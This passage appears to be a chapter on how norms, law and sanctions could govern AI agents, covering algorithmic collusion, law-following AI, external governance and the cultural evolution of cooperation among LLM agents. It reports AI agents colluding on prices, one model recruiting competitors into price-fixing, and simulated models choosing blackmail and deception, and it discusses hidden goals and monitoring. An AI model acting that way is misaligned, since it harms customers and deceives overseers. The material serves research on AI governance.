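Sellers that keep their prices high benefit one another at their customers' expense. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 4 at the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that week, a gain of 8. If its rival then charges the competitive price, the undercutter earns 6 less each week that the retaliation lasts. One week is too little to deter undercutting, but two weeks cost the undercutter 12, so undercutting no longer pays as long as the seller values later profits nearly as much as present ones.

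The second-order problem hardly arises here, because a seller whose rival has undercut it usually earns more by lowering its own price than by losing its customers. The high price is harder to sustain with many sellers, because a retaliatory price cut also hurts sellers that didn't undercut anyone, and they may mistake it for a new violation.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can discover this arrangement by themselves. Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits for each price, given the prices in the previous period. Although the programs couldn't communicate and nobody instructed them to collude, they learned to charge prices well above the competitive level. Their profits typically rose 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

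High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs could have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The retaliation generally made the first price cut unprofitable. This behavior meets Axelrod's definition of a norm, but it probably doesn't meet Bicchieri's, because it doesn't require the programs to have any view about what either seller ought to do.

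These programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which would be impractical in most real markets. LLM sellers don't have this limitation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents running GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the prompt greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of this effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. The expectation of retaliation may therefore have kept prices up even when no seller retaliated.

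Later work let LLM sellers talk directly to each other. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* that this increased collusion, and that some models were more prone to collude than others. In February 2026 the AI testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its competitors into a price-fixing arrangement while running a simulated vending-machine business. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

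A regulator can find an agreement made in messages more easily than one that exists only in how sellers respond to each other's prices. But such an agreement doesn't show that the sellers would punish anyone who broke it. Forcing one LLM seller to undercut the others, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs, would directly test whether they would.

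## Law as a shared way of classifying conduct

A fine or a boycott deters bad conduct only if enough agents agree on what counts as bad. Agreement was simple in the cleaning game, because a file either still had duplicates or it didn't. Most dealings are less clear. One buyer may treat a delivery that is a day late as a broken contract, while another hardly notices. If each buyer punishes only what it minds, sellers can't tell what to avoid, and losing one buyer's business may not be enough to deter them.

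Groups deal with this through classification institutions, meaning any process, from gossip to a supreme court, through which a group learns which conduct counts as punishable. Gossip may be enough in a small band whose members live in much the same way. As people's circumstances diverge, their views of what is wrong diverge too, and the group has more use for an identifiable body that can settle the matter.

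In *What is Law?* (2011), Hadfield and Weingast asked how such a body could guide punishment without the power to punish anyone. They observe in a later review that other accounts of the rule of law assume either an authority that can impose penalties or people with a natural taste for fairness or obedience. Their own model assumes neither. Their examples of places that apparently had law without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California.

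### Two buyers and one seller

In the model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, A and B, who pay in advance. Sometimes the seller can cut corners on an order, which saves it money but may leave the buyer with goods it can't use. No court can order a refund. The only penalty a buyer can impose is to stop buying for one period, and each decides separately whether to do so.

Suppose the price is 10 and the seller spends 6 on filling an order properly, so it earns 4. Suppose also that everyone values the next period's earnings at 90% of this period's. Cutting corners on A's order saves the seller 6. If A alone then boycotts, the seller loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so cheating still pays. If both boycott, it loses 7.2 and cheating doesn't pay. More generally, with price *P*, expense *c* and discount factor δ, deterrence takes exactly two boycotters when

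δ(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2δ(*P* − *c*)

B has little obvious reason to help A. Suppose properly delivered goods are worth 20 to a buyer, and an undeterred seller spoils one order in five. A buyer then earns 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 per period on average, and gives that up in every period it boycotts. B's boycott also doesn't get A's money back.

The buyers also differ on what counts as a spoiled order. Late goods may be useless to a buyer that keeps no spare stock, and outsiders can't easily work out which failures matter to whom. A and B therefore can't just agree to boycott whenever one of them feels cheated. The seller wouldn't know what to avoid, and neither buyer could predict when it would have to join in.

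A third party can solve this by offering a way of classifying deliveries that everyone can consult. Hadfield and Weingast call it a common logic, and their examples include English common law, rabbinical teachings and the customs of a village as its elders explain them. A common logic only classifies deliveries, but if both buyers boycott whenever a delivery is classified as wrongful, the seller knows what to avoid.

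Whether B joins the boycott depends on how often the common logic matches B's own view. Let *r* be the share of the failures B objects to that are also wrongful under the common logic. With deterrence in place, B earns 6 + 4*r* per period instead of 6. The extra 4*r* in every later period is worth 36*r* today, so B gains by giving up 6 for one boycott when *r* is above 1/6. B may therefore support a common logic that excludes most of the failures B objects to.

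This calculation assumes that B's boycott affects the future, which it does because A and the seller are watching. B's circumstances can change, so A and the seller are never sure that the common logic still suits B. If B ignores a wrong done to A, they conclude that the logic no longer suits B. A then stops boycotting too, and the seller goes back to cutting corners. B therefore punishes wrongs done to A to show that it still supports the arrangement.

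Hadfield and Weingast rule out Boyd and Richerson's solution of punishing people who fail to punish others. They find it hard to give anyone an independent reason to do so, and the buyers in their model don't share a definition of cheating to begin with.

A legal order is harder to start than to sustain, so one that would easily survive once established might never form. If A moves first, it loses 6 by boycotting alone for one period, then another 5.4 in present value if B joins it for a second. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will join, it will move first only if the common logic condemns more than 70% of the failures A objects to. The model also leaves out how groups choose among candidate institutions, so it explains how a legal order could last but not where it comes from.

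### What the classifier must be like

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller have long listed qualities that rules need in order to count as law. Hadfield and Weingast arrive at a similar list by asking what it takes to keep both buyers boycotting. Each quality depends on some feature of the model:

| Quality | Why the boycott needs it | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Buyers must be able to predict rulings on deals that nobody foresaw | Each buyer's circumstances are partly private |
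| Coverage of both buyers | Neither will boycott for rules that protect only the other | Deterrence takes both of them |
| Stability | A boycott today pays off only through later rulings | Buyers punish for future gain, not out of anger |
| Clarity, with one final answer | A missed boycott has to mean lost support, not a different reading of the rules | Buyers decide separately and learn about each other by watching |
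| Impersonal reasoning | Buyers must be able to work out a ruling without knowing who will make it | Asking about every case in advance would be too slow or too revealing |
| Openness | Buyers need a way to bring their own circumstances into the rules | Their views of wrongdoing differ and can change |

Stability and public access are built into the proof. The case for impersonal reasoning is weaker, since two buyers and a seller could ask a trusted elder about each delivery. It is stronger in a large market, where no elder could answer every question. If everyone already agreed on what counted as cheating, the group wouldn't need a classifier.

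Coverage is also a much weaker requirement than fairness. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, C, who isn't needed for the boycott to work. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, the common logic can leave out every wrong done to C and still keep the support it needs.

### Predicting how others will classify an act

Nobody who sends an AI agent to run a business can list everything it should and shouldn't do. Human employees use law and custom to fill the gaps in their instructions, but law and custom also have gaps, which is one reason societies need courts. So the agent has to predict, when it acts, how the relevant institution would classify the act and whether anyone would punish it.

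Normative competence is the ability to do this, which includes noticing sanctions, working out which action caused them, and changing behavior. In a formal version, the agent has a belief about which rules and sanctions are in force and updates it as it sees how others react. The agent is competent to within ε if, averaged over the communities it might have to work in, it earns at most ε less than an agent that knew the rules and sanctions from the start. There is a limit to how small ε can get, because even the best learner will break a rule once if that is the only way to discover it.

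Competence doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Suppose a supplier offers to file a false safety complaint against a retailer's competitor in return for a contract. The retailer's agent knows this is illegal. The complaint would bring the retailer 100, with a 5% chance of a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 50, so an agent that merely predicts sanctions well will accept. Normative *compliance* means following the community's classification even when punishment is unlikely. One way to measure it is to count how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's established pattern, giving later acts less weight.

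There is a little experimental evidence on whether language-model agents can find the right classifier. In *Normative Modules* (2024), Atrisha Sarkar, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues gave some agents a component for learning, from their interactions with others, which of several candidate institutions the group treated as authoritative. These agents reached more stable cooperation than agents without the component. The task was to choose among a few existing institutions in a small artificial world. Predicting how a real institution would classify a new case and resisting a profitable violation are different skills.

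### Choosing a supplier

An agent might select suppliers for a large retailer. It chooses among thousands of firms for hundreds of products, so no person can check each decision. Its instructions list price, quality and each supplier's record of keeping contracts. Then a local official writes to urge the retailer to drop a certain supplier.

What the agent should do depends on the official's reason. The supplier may have opposed the official's re-election, been accused of unfair labor practices, or insulted a wealthy resident. The agent's instructions don't cover any of these cases. An agent that obeys the official could anger customers and other suppliers, while one that ignores the letter could overlook a real violation of labor law.

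Some existing institutions could help with parts of this. Certificate authorities, which now vouch for the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent or firm meets certain standards, and revoke the certificate if it no longer does. Reputation records, like the ratings on shopping sites, could show how a supplier has behaved. The agent couldn't learn from either whether a supplier's politics are a proper reason to drop it.

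For that, the retailers' trade association could set up a model specification institution, a proposed kind of body in which panels of citizens, experts or jurors would write and maintain a document stating what agents should do. It would also produce labelled examples for training agents and run a service that agents could query while working. If the document tells members' agents not to give in to political pressure, the agent can work out that it shouldn't drop the supplier for opposing the official. The labor accusation is harder to judge because it matters whether a court or regulator has ruled on it. The agent could refer the accusation to the service, which would put it to a human jury or return a prediction of what a jury would decide.

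Other cases would need other sources. If a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants its money before it delivers again, a state-run service could confirm that the judgment is valid. If people on social media accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes, the agent could use the same service to check whether any court has found this to be true. A new supplier's salesperson may write emails insulting a racial group or a political party. Some communities would want the agent to reject the supplier for insulting the racial group but not the party, others would regard both insults as free speech, and others would reject anyone who brings personal attacks into business.

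The institutions are still only proposals, but there is some evidence on predicting juries. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how people and language models judge whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution. Both human jurors and models gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Similar comparisons have found cases where models and people differ, and some of these differences depend on the model. A service based on predicted verdicts would therefore need regular checks against real juries, especially for new kinds of dispute, where there are few past verdicts to learn from.

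### Rules built in before the agents run

If a designer controls all the agents, prediction may be unnecessary. In a 1995 mathematical study, Shoham and Tennenholtz examined social laws, which forbid certain actions in certain situations. A social law is useful if every agent can still reach its goals when all of them obey. For example, one-way aisles in a robot warehouse prevent head-on collisions while still letting every robot reach every shelf. Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic rules for mobile robots and proved that finding a useful social law is, in general, NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

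Social laws need no punishment because the designer builds obedience into each agent. But the designer must know all the relevant situations and goals beforehand and have authority over every agent. Neither condition holds in the case of the supplier's emails.

### Agents that follow existing law

The law already has rules for many situations that AI designers did not foresee. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would remain loyal to the person or body it works for but would refuse to do anything illegal for them. Older proposals had programmers translate a few legal rules into code, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about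 laws in ordinary language.

O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why agents won't obey the law by default. Developers can't yet reliably make an agent do what its user intends, so even a law-abiding user may have an agent that breaks the law. And an agent that does exactly what its user intends will break the law if the user wants it to. Training agents to follow moral values instead of the law raises the question of whose values to use. They cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse soldiers when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943. They think democratically enacted law is a more legitimate source of limits in a society whose members disagree about values.

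The case for law-following AI is strongest for government AI agents. Legal immunities and pardons often make it difficult to punish officials after the fact, and an AI agent has no prison sentence or ruined career to fear. Law-following AI aims to prevent the illegal act, so it depends less on sanctions than the boycott model does.

O'Keefe and colleagues make a legal and philosophical argument and don't run an experiment. The evidence that models can *understand* law is fairly good. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. The evidence on whether models *obey* the law is less encouraging. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading 2025 models chose blackmail and deception when these served their goals, even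 while acknowledging that they were violating policy.

The proposal would also create a new kind of legal entity. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) says its central innovation is to treat agents as legal actors that have duties and can be held accountable but lack the full rights of legal persons. Some workshop participants worried that this would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. Others thought that duties without any rights would not work, because a fair hearing might require a right to counsel or to appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the second point but still expect agents to need far fewer rights than people do.

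### Rules and sanctions outside the agent

Pierucci and colleagues doubt that training can guarantee obedience. A model may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training, or it may hide what it is doing. Agents that each behave well alone may also collude. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose putting the rules outside the agents, in a governance graph that specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions bring a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitoring, rewards and sanctions would make compliance the agent's best choice.

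*Institutional AI* presents the theory, and a companion paper applies it to price collusion among sellers in a simulated market. Collusion suits this approach because its effects appear in numbers such as prices and quantities. Deciding whether an insulting email should end a contract takes judgment, so some institution would still have to classify such conduct for the graph.

The argument is also in tension with Pierucci and colleagues' fear that models have hidden goals, because a designer may not know which penalties such models would want to avoid. Sanctions that remove an agent's permissions are safer in this respect, since they limit what the agent can do, whatever its goals are. But they need a monitor that detects the violation in time.

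The approaches can be combined. An agent trained to obey the law could query a model specification institution when the law is unclear, and a governance graph could suspend the agent if it disobeys. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a law-following agent might judge an act by predicting what courts would do. This is close to normative competence, with courts as the classification institution.

### Who controls the classifier

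An institution that classifies conduct for millions of agents would have great power, even if it never punished anyone itself. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers check that power because they can stop boycotting as soon as the common logic no longer suits them, and the institution then has no effect. Agents trained to enforce every ruling would remove this check, so people and firms would need a way to stop their agents from enforcing the rulings of an institution they no longer accept.

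Supporters of model specification institutions reply that democratic procedures, not AI developers, should determine who sits on the panels, much as the law regulates how courts select juries. Where membership is voluntary, as in the trade association, a retailer could also leave. These safeguards are only partial, because whoever prepares the training examples or runs the query service could still shape many decisions between panel meetings, and leaving would make little difference if every large buyer uses the same classifier.

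Law-following AI relies on legislatures and courts, but interpreting the law raises a similar problem. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should follow a law's text or its purpose. Judges disagree about this in individual cases, but a developer's answer applies to every copy of its model at once.

### Should agents punish at all?

The argument for having AI agents refuse to deal with people who break the rules is that much of the pressure to keep contracts and obey court orders now comes from ordinary firms that do this. If AI agents take over these decisions and trade with anyone, that pressure weakens, and human conduct may get worse too.

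But mistakes do much more damage when agents share a classifier. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, and someone falsely accuses it of fraud. If the customers judge separately and one in ten believes the accusation, the supplier loses ten customers. If their agents all consult one service and it wrongly classifies the supplier as fraudulent, the supplier loses all 100. Competing firms that agree to boycott a supplier may also be breaking antitrust law.

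Enforcement can go too far even when it applies the law correctly. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automated monitoring could also lead to some rules, such as those on data protection, being enforced more aggressively than legislators intended.

In a cautious version, agents would obey the rules themselves but would refuse to deal with an accused party only after a formal ruling that the party could appeal. Law-following AI requires less, mainly that agents refuse to break the law themselves. That seems the better starting point while classifiers remain untested, although it leaves most enforcement to people.

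### One classification for many communities

The boycott model works only if each question has a single answer. People who disagree about insults and free speech won't accept the same answer everywhere, but answers can differ from place to place as long as it is clear which institution decides what. A religious group can shun members for dressing immodestly, while state law forbids it to harm children. Similarly, a trade association could set standards of civility for its members' agents within limits set by national law.

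This becomes difficult when a deal crosses a boundary between communities. If the retailer's community would reject the supplier over its salesperson's emails, and the supplier's community would consider that unfair discrimination, each side's agents may punish the other for following its own classifier. Courts have rules for deciding which country's law applies to a contract, but informal norms have no comparable rules.

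Limiting agents to law avoids some of these conflicts, because law leaves many disputed matters open. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the proposal, required agents to follow a defined set of human rules rather than every law. Someone would still have to choose the set, and an agent working in several countries would need more than one.

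## How norms are learned and passed on

Most norms have no court or trade association to tell an agent what the community punishes, so an agent that joins a group late has to learn them from what the others do. Suppose a new agent joins the company whose agents clean their files before sending them. It sees clean files go out, but it can't tell at first whether a rule requires this or the senders do it because it suits them.

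Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, treat the newcomer's problem as one of statistical inference. Their learner assumes that the others share some set of norms and pursue their own interests within it. An action that goes against the actor's interest is then evidence of a norm. The learner works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. A prohibition specifies an action and the result that makes it wrong, such as stepping onto a spot with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a time limit, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.
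2. When another agent acts, the learner works out how likely that action would be with and without each rule, and updates the rule's probability.
3. It plans its own actions to earn as much as it can under the rules it believes in. It may obey every rule whose probability is above a threshold. Alternatively, it may draw a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obey those for a few steps, and draw again.

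In the cleaning game, skipping pays 1 more than cleaning. The model makes the probability of an action proportional to *e* raised to the action's value, so an agent under no rule would clean with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 0.27. If a rule makes skipping count as a loss of 2, cleaning becomes better by 1 and its probability rises to 0.73. A newcomer that starts by giving the rule a probability of 0.2 and then sees one agent clean a file should raise it to

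(0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27) = 0.40

Four more cleaned files raise the newcomer's confidence in the rule to 0.97. One skipped file would then lower it only to 0.93, so the newcomer can keep believing the rule exists even if someone occasionally breaks it.

Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidate rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets. That is too many for a program to check, so the learner updates its belief in each rule as if it were the only one.

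### What the newcomer learned

The simulations took place in a small artificial world where agents eat apples. The apples grow back more slowly when agents have picked most of the nearby ones or when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer learned most of these from them within 300 steps. Earlier methods based on trial and error had needed millions of steps.

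The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. Some false rules nearly duplicated real ones, such as a pollution limit of 40% instead of 30%. Others came from coincidence. The newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning meant it never saw anyone move then. It also largely missed a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed, so the newcomer's confidence in the rule averaged only 0.4.

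Oldenburg and Tan also replaced agents as they reached the end of a fixed lifespan. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations faded even with lifespans of 600 steps. Every agent can show that it respects a prohibition, while an obligation is visible only when something triggers it. Here each obligation also applied to only one role, and a young cleaner had just one older cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also resampled which rules to obey, so they often dropped a task halfway and left others with less evidence that it was a duty.

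In a final test, three learners started with no norms and came to share some without any punishment. This is partly because each learner assumes that the others already know the norms. It can therefore mistake another learner's experiment for an established norm and start to comply, and the learner that was experimenting then takes this compliance as confirmation. Many of the resulting norms were silly rules that helped nobody.

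These agents were purpose-built planners, not language models, and Oldenburg and Tan gave them a motive to comply. The results are therefore about how agents learn what the norms are, and don't explain why agents would obey them.

### Copying the successful and copying the majority

The theory of cultural evolution describes how a population changes as its members learn from one another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, list three conditions for it: behaviour has to vary, agents have to pass it on, and some variants have to be more likely to spread than others. The copies don't have to be exact. Which variants spread depends on whom the learners copy.

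One option is to copy whoever is doing well. In a standard formula, which Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use for their rule-based agents, an agent with payoff *P*₁ that meets one with payoff *P*₂ adopts the other's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(*P*₂ − *P*₁)))

where δ measures how much payoffs matter. Suppose half of a group cleans its files and partners meet at random. Cleaners then average 1.5 and skippers 2.5. If δ is 1, a cleaner that meets a skipper switches with probability 0.73, while a skipper that meets a cleaner switches with probability 0.27. Cleaning declines, although everyone would earn more if everyone cleaned.

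Learners can also copy the majority. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the usual rule for this in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). If a fraction *p* of the group now cleans, the fraction after one round of learning is

*p*′ = *p* + *D* · *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The rule follows if each learner looks at three others chosen at random. When two of the three clean, someone who copied one of them at random would clean with probability 2/3, but a conformist cleans with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* runs from 0 for random copying to 1 for always following the majority. When only one cleans, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − *D*/3. When all three agree, the learner copies them. Averaging over the possible samples gives the rule.

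With *p* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624 in one round and to about 0.97 after ten. Starting from 0.4, it falls to 0.376 in one round. Any majority grows under this rule if *D* is above 0, whereas with the majority-force curve a small lead grew only if β was above 1.

The two kinds of copying can work against each other. Suppose copying the successful lowers the share of cleaners by *s* · *p*(1 − *p*) per round. The total change is then *p*(1 − *p*)[*D*(2*p* − 1) − *s*]. If *D* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, cleaning spreads when more than 60% of the group cleans and declines below that share.

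Henrich and Boyd applied similar reasoning to punishment. In a group that mostly complies, punishers do almost as well as everyone else, so their disadvantage *s* is tiny and even weak conformity can outweigh it. But conformity, like punishment, can preserve a wasteful norm.

### Selection between groups

A behaviour that becomes less common within every group can still become more common overall. Suppose two groups of 100 agents play the cleaning game, with each agent paired randomly with others from its own group. In the first group 80 agents clean, and in the second 20 do. Skippers earn 1 more than cleaners in both groups, but the average earnings per agent are 2.6 in the first and 1.4 in the second. If agents leave copies in proportion to their earnings, cleaners drop from 80% to 74% of the first group and from 20% to 9% of the second. But they rise from 50% to 51% of all agents because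 the first group grows much faster.

The advantage is temporary. Cleaners reach 53% in the next round but fall to 43% two rounds later, because skippers keep gaining inside the larger group. Selection between groups has a lasting effect only if something keeps the groups different. Conformity can do this by pulling a group with a majority of cleaners towards all cleaning and a group with a minority towards none. Punishment can also keep groups different.

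Researchers disagree about how much of human cooperation this process explains, partly because it may be too slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of groups dying out in New Guinea, that a single useful custom would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Boyd and Richerson later argued that customs can spread much faster if people copy the customs of more successful neighbours, because no group then has to die out.

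The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argued that cultures don't evolve by natural selection, which works on things that make many copies of themselves with random errors. In his view, people design many cultural changes, and a "successful" society is usually one that became rich or powerful rather than one that left many copies. He thought reciprocity and concern for reputation explain most of what group selection was supposed to explain. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides accept that groups differ and that some customs help a group prosper.

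### When language models copy success

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether generosity would build up among LLM agents over ten generations. Each generation had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair chose how many units to give up, and its partner received twice as many. No two agents met more than once, so generosity could benefit a donor only through its reputation. Donors saw what their partner had given in the previous round, what the partner's own recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

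The six richest agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified this advice to write strategies of their own. The experiment used 2024 models and had five runs for each:

| Model | Average resources over ten generations | Change in share donated per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three runs of five | +4.35% |
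| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% |

How much the first generation gave away seemed to affect whether a run succeeded. First-generation agents gave away 50 to 54% on average in the three successful Claude runs, and 44 and 47% in the two others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't start below some threshold, although five runs are too few to establish one. Claude groups did better when agents could spend units to punish others. Gemini groups used this option in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

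Selection may not have caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The experiment didn't control for the possibility that a model tends to write kinder strategies whenever it is asked to revise one, which would raise generosity even if the survivors were chosen at random.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a different setting. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each model. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control,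 there was no money and the program removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs this could be chance. About half of the improvement in the market may therefore have come from the rewriting. The agents never interacted, so this wasn't a test of norms, but it shows how large an effect rewriting alone could have had in the donor game, which lacked this control.

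Copying successful agents can also fail because their success is visible before its later effects are. Gupta and colleagues had LLM agents fish a shared lake, where each catch depended on the agent's effort and on how many fish were left. The agents had to eat a fixed amount each round, and nobody told them how their choices affected later catches. After fishing, they could punish another agent, see how well a few others had done, and vote on a group norm, which they wrote in ordinary language. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

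To see which part of this kept the lake going, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the view of others' results, or both. They did this with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B:

| What agents had | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 rounds |
| Others' results only | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote only | 27.1 rounds |

Groups that started with selfish norms, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", lasted 38.2 rounds with the vote alone and sometimes did better than groups that had both. Agents that can see others' results may imitate whoever is catching the most at that moment, and in a shared lake that agent is likely to be overfishing. But the vote didn't help every model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two averaged 32.3.

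Unselfish norms weren't always better either. When fish grew back quickly, groups of smaller models that started with norms like "Preserve the lake for future generations" sometimes fished so little that an agent starved. The study is also only a loose test of copying successful agents, because the LLM agents read about others' results and then decided for themselves, rather than adopting anyone's strategy directly.

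### Imitating a partner

Agents can also copy whoever they happen to meet, without comparing payoffs or counting a majority. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, using small neural networks that began with no language. Two agents looked at the same scene. The speaker chose one of 100 symbols to indicate an object, and the listener had to identify the object. Both learned from the result. The listener also adjusted its own speech so that it was more likely to use the speaker's symbol for that object.

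Ten agents understood one another almost perfectly with or without this last step, but imitation made two agents more likely to use the same symbol for the same scene. It raised the rate from 54% to 94% with photographs of everyday objects, and from 76% to 93% with patches of colour. Without imitation, listeners had learned to understand several ways of speaking. Speakers agreed even less when half the agents only spoke and half only listened. With the photographs, those agents succeeded 98% of the time, yet two speakers chose the same symbol in less than 2% of cases. Success was also a poor measure of agreement on Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks.

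Imitation worked about equally well in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 91 to 92% agreement. A new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to learn a language that had formed without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation had been strongest. Languages formed with imitation also used fewer symbols, and used them more consistently. However, stronger imitation made communication slightly less successful. Toquebiau and colleagues conclude that shared conventions and transmission reinforce each other.

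### How far the comparison with people holds

People have to reconstruct a norm from what others do and tell them, but an operator can copy an agent's instructions and notes word for word. The river-cleaning duty that faded between generations would last as long as the copied text did. The prediction that rarely visible duties disappear first therefore holds only where agents learn from how others behave, for example when they belong to companies that don't share their prompts. Copying from a few winners can also remove variety quickly. In a second market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs but never in the control, even though the model had reworded the prompt at each step.

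Shared training makes it harder to infer a norm from behavior. The newcomer in the cleaning example learned from each clean file because an agent under no rule would probably have skipped the work. If the others are copies of a model that training has made tidy, they might clean with the same probability, 0.73, even without a rule. The clean files would then be no evidence of a norm, however many the newcomer saw. The fishing groups suggest this is a real problem. Models from the same provider ended up with similar patterns of agreement on norms, and the model a group ran mattered much more than whether the group had started with selfish or unselfish norms.

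Selection between groups may become both easier and harder. An operator with many teams can delete the worst one and duplicate the best one overnight, which removes the doubt about speed and much of Pinker's objection about copies. But selection requires teams that differ, and large groups running the same model tend to settle on the same strong option, so the operator may have little to choose between.

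The greatest difference is that developers decide which models to train further and users decide which agents to keep. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) suggests studying training on human feedback as a form of cultural selection. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated society with explicit selection, in which an observer scored each agent on how well it followed the current norms, and the best-scoring agents survived and had offspring. The researchers also set the direction in which the norms would change.

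Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much protection human control provides. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels (who devised the early naming game) and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" setting, where people choose which systems to copy, from an open "ecosystem", where nobody does. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Boudry, treats current AI development as a breeder setting and compares it to domestication. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that people will decide, at least at first, which systems get computing power. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but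 catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

The second market in the arithmetic experiment is a simple example of people setting up selection badly. It charged agents for each token they wrote and didn't penalise wrong answers. Token use fell by about half, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues hadn't told the agents about the charge, so none of them was deliberately skipping the working to avoid it.

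The prediction that copying the successful erodes norms that benefit others therefore seems to hold for AI agents too, but whose success counts will depend on who owns the agents. In the cleaning game, a firm that runs both agents gains 2 from every clean file, so it has a reason to keep agents that clean. If each agent belongs to a different firm, the sender's owner does better by replacing an agent that cleans with one that skips cleaning, unless it expects the other firm to respond.

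## How groups of agents write, test and revise rules

The fishing groups that voted on a norm deliberately chose a written rule, whereas the naming-game conventions grew out of many separate meetings. Agents can discuss a written rule, compare it with alternatives and change it. But a group's agreement on a rule is a poor guide to whether it works, because the group can agree on a rule that nobody follows or that does no good when followed.

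### Four tests of a norm

Suppose the company's agents adopt a rule that every sender must run a checking program on its file, in order to reduce errors in the accounts. There are four separate ways to test the rule:

| Test | Question | How to check it here |
|---|---|---|
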